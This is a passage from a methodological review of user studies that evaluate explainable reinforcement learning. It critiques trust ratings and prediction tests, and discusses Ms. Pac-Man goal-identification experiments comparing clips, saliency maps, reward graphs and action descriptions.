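Silva and colleagues found that people who gave higher ratings tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.15, p = 0.01), and they conclude that explainability improves performance. But the correlation accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy, and doing well may have led people to give higher ratings. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question, so those who were doing well may have rated the agent more generously. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is a better test of whether explanations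 improve performance, and that comparison showed no effect.

### A warning from decision support

Prediction scores can also mislead. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared predicting an AI's decisions with making decisions with its help. Participants saw 24 pictures of plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave answers that were right 75% of the time. For each participant, it explained 12 of its answers by showing four similar plates and the other 12 by listing the ingredients it had recognised.

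In one experiment, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, people made the decisions themselves. Of the 102 people in that analysis, 65 had the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 had the recommendation alone and 18 had no help.

| Measure | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: correct answers | 64% | 64% |
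| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed similar plates than when it listed ingredients, and 62% preferred the similar plates. People who made their own decisions trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version, but they were significantly better at catching the AI's mistakes when it showed similar plates (p = 0.01).

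Buçinca and colleagues think the difference is due to attention. Someone who has to predict the AI must study its explanation, whereas someone making a decision can just accept the recommendation. They also watched 11 people make the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction experiment did. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. With only 11 people, most of them graduate students, this result is too weak to establish that attention is the cause.

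The experiments support the warning about trust better than the warning about prediction tests. People's preference between the two explanations reversed from one task to the other, but their overall accuracy did not differ significantly between explanations in either task. Accuracy differed only when the AI was wrong. Still, a researcher with only the prediction results would have judged the explanations equally effective and missed the difference that matters most for safety.

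The prediction scores are also low. Participants scored 64%, but they knew the true answer and could have scored 75% by ignoring the explanations and assuming that the AI was always right. In the other experiment, people with explanations got 74% right, compared with 68% for those with only the recommendation and 46% for those with no help. Even with explanations, people did no better than the AI would have done alone.

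### Testing trees on decisions

The driving study used only a prediction test, so it can't show whether the tree would help somebody decide when to overrule the car. *Human-Centered Specification and Explanation for Mixed-Initiative Interactions* (Tambwekar, 2024), a doctoral thesis, describes a follow-up that comes closer to testing this. Participants directed a car through a simulated city, choosing a turn at each junction with suggestions from an AI. They saw three kinds of explanation: a sentence, a picture with important regions highlighted, and a decision tree with the relevant path highlighted.

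People significantly preferred the sentences to the trees and the pictures. This is better evidence for the preference side of the trade-off than the original study offered. The pictures led people to accept more bad suggestions. People made longer runs of mistakes with the pictures and the sentences than with the trees, but they took longer to read the trees. A driver approaching a junction may not have that time, so the explanation that is most accurate in a laboratory may not be the best one to use while driving.

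These studies still tested people with the AI beside them. Tambwekar argues that the right measure depends on the explanation's purpose. If it is meant for finding the agent's faults, the measure should be how much better people get at predicting the agent, and if it is meant for teaching, how well they perform on their own. The last study in the thesis tested explanations for teaching, using the board game Risk. It compared explanations that people could choose, explanations that a program chose for them, and three other conditions. On a test task, the groups with personalised explanations did better than the others, but the differences fell just short of significance (p = 0.06 and 0.07).

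### Following a tree of unnamed numbers

Researchers continue to pair a prediction test with a trust rating. In *ReShap*, 50 people each used a decision tree copied from a trained Ms. Pac-Man agent to answer four questions about which action the tree would choose. The researchers also timed them and asked them once, at the end, to rate their trust in the tree. A nearly identical study, in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), used 30 people who all had training in reinforcement learning, so its results would be weak evidence about people without it.

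*ReShap* charts the answers, times and trust ratings in an appendix, but its text gives no accuracy figure, average rating or significance test. It still concludes that the method preserves "human comprehensibility and trust". The study didn't compare the method with another explanation or a control group, so even high scores would be hard to interpret.

The tree itself is a bigger problem. Unlike the lander's speed, the features in the Ms. Pac-Man tree have no clear meaning, which the researchers acknowledge and hope to fix in future work. They are 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, and the first question in the tree is whether feature 13 is 0.81 or lower. A reader could get all four answers right without knowing whether feature 13 has anything to do with ghosts, just as someone could work through the MountainCar sums with a calculator.

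The description of the questions also doesn't match the printed tree. It lists values for features 2, 4 and 12, but a reader needs the value of feature 13 to take the first step. The participants may have used a different tree, or the list may be wrong. The researchers also cut the printed trees to three levels to make them readable, but measured how well the full trees play. The evidence on readability and the evidence on playing ability may therefore come from different trees.

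A perfect prediction score would not show that a policy is worth learning either. Another Ms. Pac-Man agent in the same paper chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, so its tree is a single box and anyone could predict its actions perfectly.

The study contains no application test, since participants didn't have to play the game. They also didn't have to explain why an action was sensible, and they predicted only the tree's actions, not the network's. An experimenter could test more with the same 50 people by showing them short clips of the network playing, taking the tree away, and asking what Ms. Pac-Man will do next.

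The trust rating also needs a comparison. The experimenter could give half the participants a tree that plays badly and show everyone clips of their tree playing. If people trusted both trees equally, a high rating for the good tree would not be evidence that it deserved trust.

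## Recognising what a Pac-Man agent is trying to do

A person who can work out Ms. Pac-Man's next move from a decision tree may still not know whether the agent is collecting dots, hunting ghosts or only trying to stay alive. Two groups of researchers trained several agents on the game with different rewards and tested how well people could tell what each agent was trying to do.

### Game clips and heat maps

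A clip summary shows an agent's behaviour in a short video of selected moments from its games. Another way to show it is a saliency map, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a heat map over the agent's input image, marking the pixels that matter most for its decision. Researchers can find these pixels by, for example, covering part of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changes.

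Clips show what the agent does over time, but not which parts of the screen influenced it. A saliency map shows those influences for a single decision, without showing what the agent would do in other situations. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) therefore tested whether people understand Ms. Pac-Man agents better when they get both, in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*.

They recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play and chose five moments with an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It gives every game state *s* an importance:

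importance = highest Q(*s*, *a*) − second-highest Q(*s*, *a*)

As in the kitchen study, Q is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a*. Suppose a ghost is close behind and going left is worth 30, while the next best action is worth 12. The state's importance is the difference, 18. In a quiet corridor where every direction is worth about 20, the importance is close to 0. The algorithm selects the most important states first and skips any that are too similar to one it has already selected. Each clip also includes the ten states before and after the selected one, and lasts about three seconds.

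An earlier version of the algorithm subtracted the lowest Q instead of the second-highest. Huber and colleagues changed this because some of the Atari controller's nine actions overlap, so the agents had ignored a few of them and the lowest Q meant little. But the new formula could miss some of the moments that people would most want to see, because "left" and "up-left" often do the same thing. If the network correctly values both at 30 and turning right at −50, the importance is 0, even though turning right would be disastrous.

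To make the saliency maps, the researchers started from the Q-value of the agent's chosen action and worked backwards through the network. They divided that value among the units that had contributed to it until every pixel had a share. In the layers that scan the image for patterns, they followed only the strongest contributor, which kept the marked area small. They coloured the marked pixels green in the video.

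The maps depended on what the network had learned, since they changed when the researchers randomised its weights. But the preprint of the study, *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020), acknowledges that the maps were not specific to particular actions, so someone who wanted to know why the agent went left and not right would learn little from them. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already warned that researchers often used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents without good evidence that the maps were useful for this.

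### Three agents and four groups

Huber and colleagues trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents on different rewards. In the game, a player scores by eating dots and avoiding ghosts, and a power pill makes the ghosts edible for a short time.

- The regular agent got rewards for ordinary game points.
- The power-pill agent got rewards only for eating power pills.
- The fear-ghosts agent got rewards for ordinary points and a penalty of 100 whenever a ghost caught it.

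The researchers recruited 133 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who played the game and passed a quiz on its rules before the main tasks. They randomly divided the workers into four groups of 33 or 34. Two groups saw the chosen clips and two saw clips of random moments. In each pair, one group also saw the green saliency maps. No group saw maps alone, because each map belongs to a particular moment and somebody has to decide which moments to show.

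In the first task, participants watched each agent's clips, described its strategy, and chose from a list of six objects up to three that were most important to the agent. Two of the researchers had set the marking scheme in advance. For the power-pill agent, choosing power pills or Pac-Man earned a point and any other choice lost one. In the second task, participants compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf. The researchers hid the on-screen score, and participants earned a bonus for choosing the agent with the higher average score. After each task, participants rated their satisfaction with the videos.

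| Clips | Saliency maps | Object score, all three agents | Chose the better agent | Satisfaction in first task, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Chosen | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Chosen | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

### What the clips and the maps added

People who saw the chosen clips got higher object scores than those who saw random clips, both without maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001). They also named the agents' specific goals more often. Without maps, they were better at choosing the stronger agent (p = 0.014). On that task, people who saw random clips scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so those clips taught them almost nothing about which agent was better.

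This probably worked because Q-values estimate the agent's own reward. For the power-pill agent, the largest gaps between actions' Q-values should occur near power pills, so an algorithm that looks for large gaps will tend to find scenes that reveal the goal. Each agent had only one set of chosen clips, while the random clips came in ten sets, so some of the advantage could come from a lucky set. But the preprint describes two earlier experiments, with 88 people in total, in which clips chosen by importance helped people pick the better of two agents.

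The saliency maps did not significantly improve any result. The most promising difference was among people who saw chosen clips, who described the agents' strategies better if they also had maps (2.13 compared with 1.50, p = 0.088). Their descriptions were better mainly because they mentioned that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man. That is correct, but people could have seen it from where the maps were green, without knowing what the agent was trying to do.

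Adding the maps to random clips may have done harm, as the object score was 0.73 with them and 1.50 without. The researchers used one-sided tests for improvement, which gave p = 0.965 here. A one-sided test for harm would have given about 0.035, and a two-sided test about 0.07. Yet with the same clips, the maps seemed to help people choose the better agent (p = 0.062). Neither result is convincing, because both are close to the significance threshold and they suggest opposite effects.

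The participants' comments suggest why the maps failed. One wrote that they did not believe the highlighting "was useful or relevant", and another found the green area hard to see. Fewer than a third of the written justifications in the map groups mentioned the maps. In pilot studies, agents whose attention was spread widely had not yet learned what was important, but some people thought they were good because they seemed to be considering more information.

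Expertise might help with this. Among participants who had taken an AI course or done AI research, those with maps picked the better agent more often than those with only the chosen clips. But the four groups included just 19 such people, so this result is only a reason to run another experiment. A follow-up by Septon, Huber and colleagues, *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), kept the clips and replaced the maps with reward decomposition, which divides the reward an agent expects into its sources, such as dots and ghosts.

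### Choosing between four goals

Huber and colleagues had to decide for themselves which objects and descriptions were correct. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used a test that needs less judgement. (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents and asked people to pick each agent's goal from a list:

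- **Eat dots:** a reward of 1 for each dot.
- **Eat energy pills and ghosts:** a reward of 1 for each power pill and each ghost.
- **Survive:** a reward of 0.5 for every time step alive.
- **Lose a life:** a penalty of 0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The last goal makes no sense for a human player. The researchers included it because a developer may need to spot an agent that is behaving irrationally.

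They recruited 100 people through Prolific. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- **Video:** what the agent did from a similar position during its training.
- **Expected rewards:** a graph and a written description of the rewards the agent expects over the next 40 time steps.
- **Next action:** a sentence describing the agent's next move.
- **Saliency map:** an image marking what most influences the next move.

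The 25% guessing rate is a better baseline than usual because the researchers paired each of 20 game positions with all four goals. The position alone therefore gives no clue to the goal, and someone who ignored the explanations would average 25% however they chose their answers.

| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct when confident | Ease, out of 5 | Understanding, out of 5 |
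|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The confidence columns combine answers marked "confident" and "very confident".

Each percentage comes from 400 answers, so guessing would have a standard error of about 2 points. The percentage for the video is far above chance, while those for the next-action description and the saliency map are within two standard errors of chance.

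With the expected rewards, people recognised the agent's goal more often than chance overall, but mostly because of one goal. They recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a participant who noticed the minus sign could identify it without understanding anything else. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%.

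The next-action description had a similar exception, with 46.5% correct for "survive". People's tendency to choose "survive" probably explains much of the difference. They gave that answer 36% of the time with this explanation, so they would have been right about 36% of the time on that goal even if they had ignored the description.

Even with the video, people confused goals that lead to similar behaviour. They recognised the agent that ate pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the one that ate dots only 40.5% of the time, and usually mistook it for the first. The mistake is understandable, because an agent has to run over dots on its way to a ghost.

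With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which parts of the screen matter for a given goal. People see green around an object and assume that the agent wants it, which consistently misleads them.

The map came from SARFA, a method that *Explain Your Move* (2019) had presented as easier for people to interpret than earlier saliency methods. The evidence included human studies in which people solved chess puzzles. The two results are compatible. SARFA marks what matters for the next move, which is what a player is looking for in a chess puzzle, but a Pac-Man agent might make the same left turn to eat a dot, chase a ghost or escape one.

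The test therefore favours the two explanations that look further ahead, both of which Towers had developed in earlier work. This does not make the results wrong, since the test has an objective answer key and the researchers published the data. The low scores for the other two explanations show only that they are poor at revealing goals, which nobody had designed them to do.

### Why a goal is hard to fake

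A participant who wants to please the researchers or finish quickly can rate any explanation 5 out of 5, but wanting to recognise the right goal isn't enough to do it. The researchers set the correct answer when they chose the agent's reward, before anyone saw an explanation, so it doesn't depend on how polite the participant is or how polished the explanation is.

Luck is also easy to account for. The chance of guessing all four goals correctly is 1 in 256, so usually nobody in a group of 100 guessers would do it. With the video, 11 people did. We can't do the same calculation for ratings, because nobody knows what average rating a useless explanation would get. In the study by Silva and colleagues, even people who had seen no explanation gave high ratings.

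People can pass a goal test by relying on a superficial clue, such as the minus sign in the expected rewards. The difficulty also depends on the options. Telling an agent that hunts ghosts from one that tries to die requires much less understanding than telling apart two ghost hunters that take different risks.

A subtler problem is that the answer key treats the reward used in training as the correct answer, but the agent may not have learned to pursue it well. Towers and colleagues noticed that their agents sometimes made moves that were poor for their goals. If an agent rewarded for surviving blunders into a ghost, a careful participant who answers "lose a life" has described the behaviour accurately but gets no credit. Researchers could reduce this problem by first checking that experts who watch full games can recognise each goal. This check would also show how much room for improvement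 each explanation leaves.

### Confident and wrong

People marked 54% of their answers as confident or very confident, but only 38% of those were right, barely more than the 35% for all answers. "Confident" does not correspond to an exact probability, so some people may have meant only that they preferred one option to the others. But with the saliency map, confident answers were right 24% of the time, no better than guessing, so even that weaker kind of confidence is hard to justify.

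With the video, people's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Confident answers were correct 57% of the time, compared with about 46% for the rest. With the next-action description, confidence gave no such indication. Accuracy was 28.6% for "unconfident", 28.7% for "neutral" and 29.7% for "confident". Towers and colleagues say that accuracy fell as confidence rose, but their figures show this only at the extremes, which contain few answers.

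After each set of four questions, people also rated how easy the goals were to identify and how well the explanation helped them understand. The researchers found no correlation between these ratings and accuracy, and they conclude that self-reports can't show whether an explanation works. They describe the same combination of high confidence and poor performance in two earlier studies, including the one by Septon and colleagues.

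The lack of correlation between individuals is weaker evidence than it seems, because four questions measure a person's ability very roughly. Someone with an even chance on each question will average two correct answers, but will often get one or three by luck. With the saliency map, almost everybody was guessing, so there were no real differences in understanding for the ratings to reflect.

On average, people gave the next-action description nearly the same rating for understanding as the video (3.50 and 3.56), although their accuracy was 24 points lower. Perhaps they were rating how well they understood the description rather than the agent. The expected rewards had the lowest ratings on every question but the second-highest accuracy. A researcher who relied on ratings would have correctly chosen the explanation with the highest accuracy but rejected the one with the second highest.

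The time people took was a better guide to their accuracy than their opinions were. Those who spent longer on the questions tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.325). The researchers call this weak, but with 100 people it is about three standard errors from zero. The correlation may partly reflect people who rushed through the survey for the payment, since there were no attention checks after the opening questions.

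### When more explanation helps

The video probably did better because it contained more information about what the agent does over time, though adding information can also have drawbacks. Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward decomposition, separately and together, with people with no training in AI. According to Huber and colleagues, a first report in 2019 found that the combination helped people describe how the agent worked, while the maps alone had only a marginal effect (p = 0.086) and gave no clear advantage in predicting its actions.

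In a fuller report in 2020, Anderson and colleagues found that the combined explanation gave people the most complete picture of the agent but demanded a lot of mental effort. In some situations, people who had both kinds of explanation predicted the agent's next action worse than people who had one or neither. People with a fuller picture can think of more possible reasons for an action, and they may pick the wrong one when they have to choose quickly. Experimenters needed people's descriptions of the agent to see the fuller picture and a prediction test to see the mistakes.

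In other cases, people's performance and ratings improve together. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* includes a second study, besides the one in which people showed only a limited preference for the new summaries. Its 21 participants answered questions about a team of search-and-rescue robots, such as when two robots would do a certain task. Each robot acts on its own limited view, so the order of some tasks varies. The new explanations separated what must happen first from what may need to happen first, while the older kind listed only conditions treated as certain.

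Participants answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations, for all three types of question (p ≤ 0.01). The differences were large, between 2.2 and 3.0 standard deviations. Participants also rated the new explanations significantly higher on all seven scales, including understanding, satisfaction and trust.

In the first study, with 20 people, the new summaries raised the average number of correct answers from 3.10 to 4.25 out of 6. Of the seven ratings, only completeness was significantly higher (p ≤ 0.04), and with seven tests, one such result could easily be due to chance.

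The most likely reason for the difference is that the older explanations in the second study left out information that participants needed to answer the questions, and participants could presumably tell that something was missing. The ratings may also agree with the scores partly because the scores influenced them. If the researchers told participants their accuracy before asking for ratings, as they did in the first study, those who scored badly had an obvious reason to rate an explanation lower.

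### Whether to keep asking people

Gyevnar and Towers base their case for objective measures on what they call actionability, an explanation's ability to affect what people do. Like Tambwekar, they want the explanation's purpose to determine the measure, so researchers should first state the purpose and the audience, then choose a task that shows whether those people achieve that purpose. Research groups that use the same tasks can also compare their explanations directly, which they can't do with ratings from differently worded questionnaires.

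Most of this is convincing, but the argument works only if the task resembles what it is meant to simulate. An objective measure of the wrong skill can mislead researchers as badly as a rating can. Towers and colleagues present goal identification as a way to simulate debugging, but a developer usually knows what reward she gave her agent. She needs to find where its behaviour departs from what she intended, and choosing from a list of four goals is at best a rough substitute for that.

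*XRL-Bench* (2024) takes the more extreme position that explanations are better measured without people. It warns that relying too heavily on human evaluation may favour persuasive explanations, because people like simple ones. Persuasiveness can raise a rating, but it can't help anyone pick the right goal out of four, so the risk is a good reason to test people's performance rather than exclude them.

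The argument for keeping ratings is that scores leave out some things that matter about an explanation, such as the effort it takes to use. The combined explanation in Anderson's study and the expected rewards in Towers's both gave people useful information but took effort to use, and answer times alone are too noisy to measure that effort.

Another question is whether people will use an explanation when nobody is paying them to. There is little evidence that ratings predict this, because none of these studies let people choose whether to look at the explanation. Someone who says she would use it may not, just as people predicted the driving agent's actions best with the decision tree but found text more useful. The researchers could have hidden each explanation behind a button and counted how often people pressed it. Huber and colleagues came closest to measuring actual use by counting how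 often people mentioned the saliency maps in their reasons.

The best argument for asking people is that their answers can show why an explanation failed. A score of 22.5% shows that a saliency map did not help people recognise goals, but it gives a designer little idea of what to change. The written comments and pilot interviews that Huber and colleagues collected point to specific problems, such as highlights that are hard to follow in a moving video and viewers who take scattered attention for a sign of skill. Ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 would not have revealed these problems, though.

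People rated the better explanation higher when the difference was large. They preferred the chosen clips to random ones, the video to the other three explanations, and the complete answers about the robots to the incomplete ones. Ratings were less reliable in less obvious cases. Satisfaction hardly changed when the saliency maps halved the object score for random clips, and ratings of understanding were almost the same for the video as for a sentence that left people close to guessing. Since researchers mostly need experiments for the less obvious cases, they should not use a rating of understanding as evidence that people understood.

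Questions about effort, open questions about what went wrong, and a confidence rating for each answer are all worth keeping. But experimenters need more than four questions per explanation to compare confidence with accuracy properly. Towers and colleagues say that if they ran the survey again, they might show each person three kinds of explanation instead of four and ask ten or twelve questions about each.
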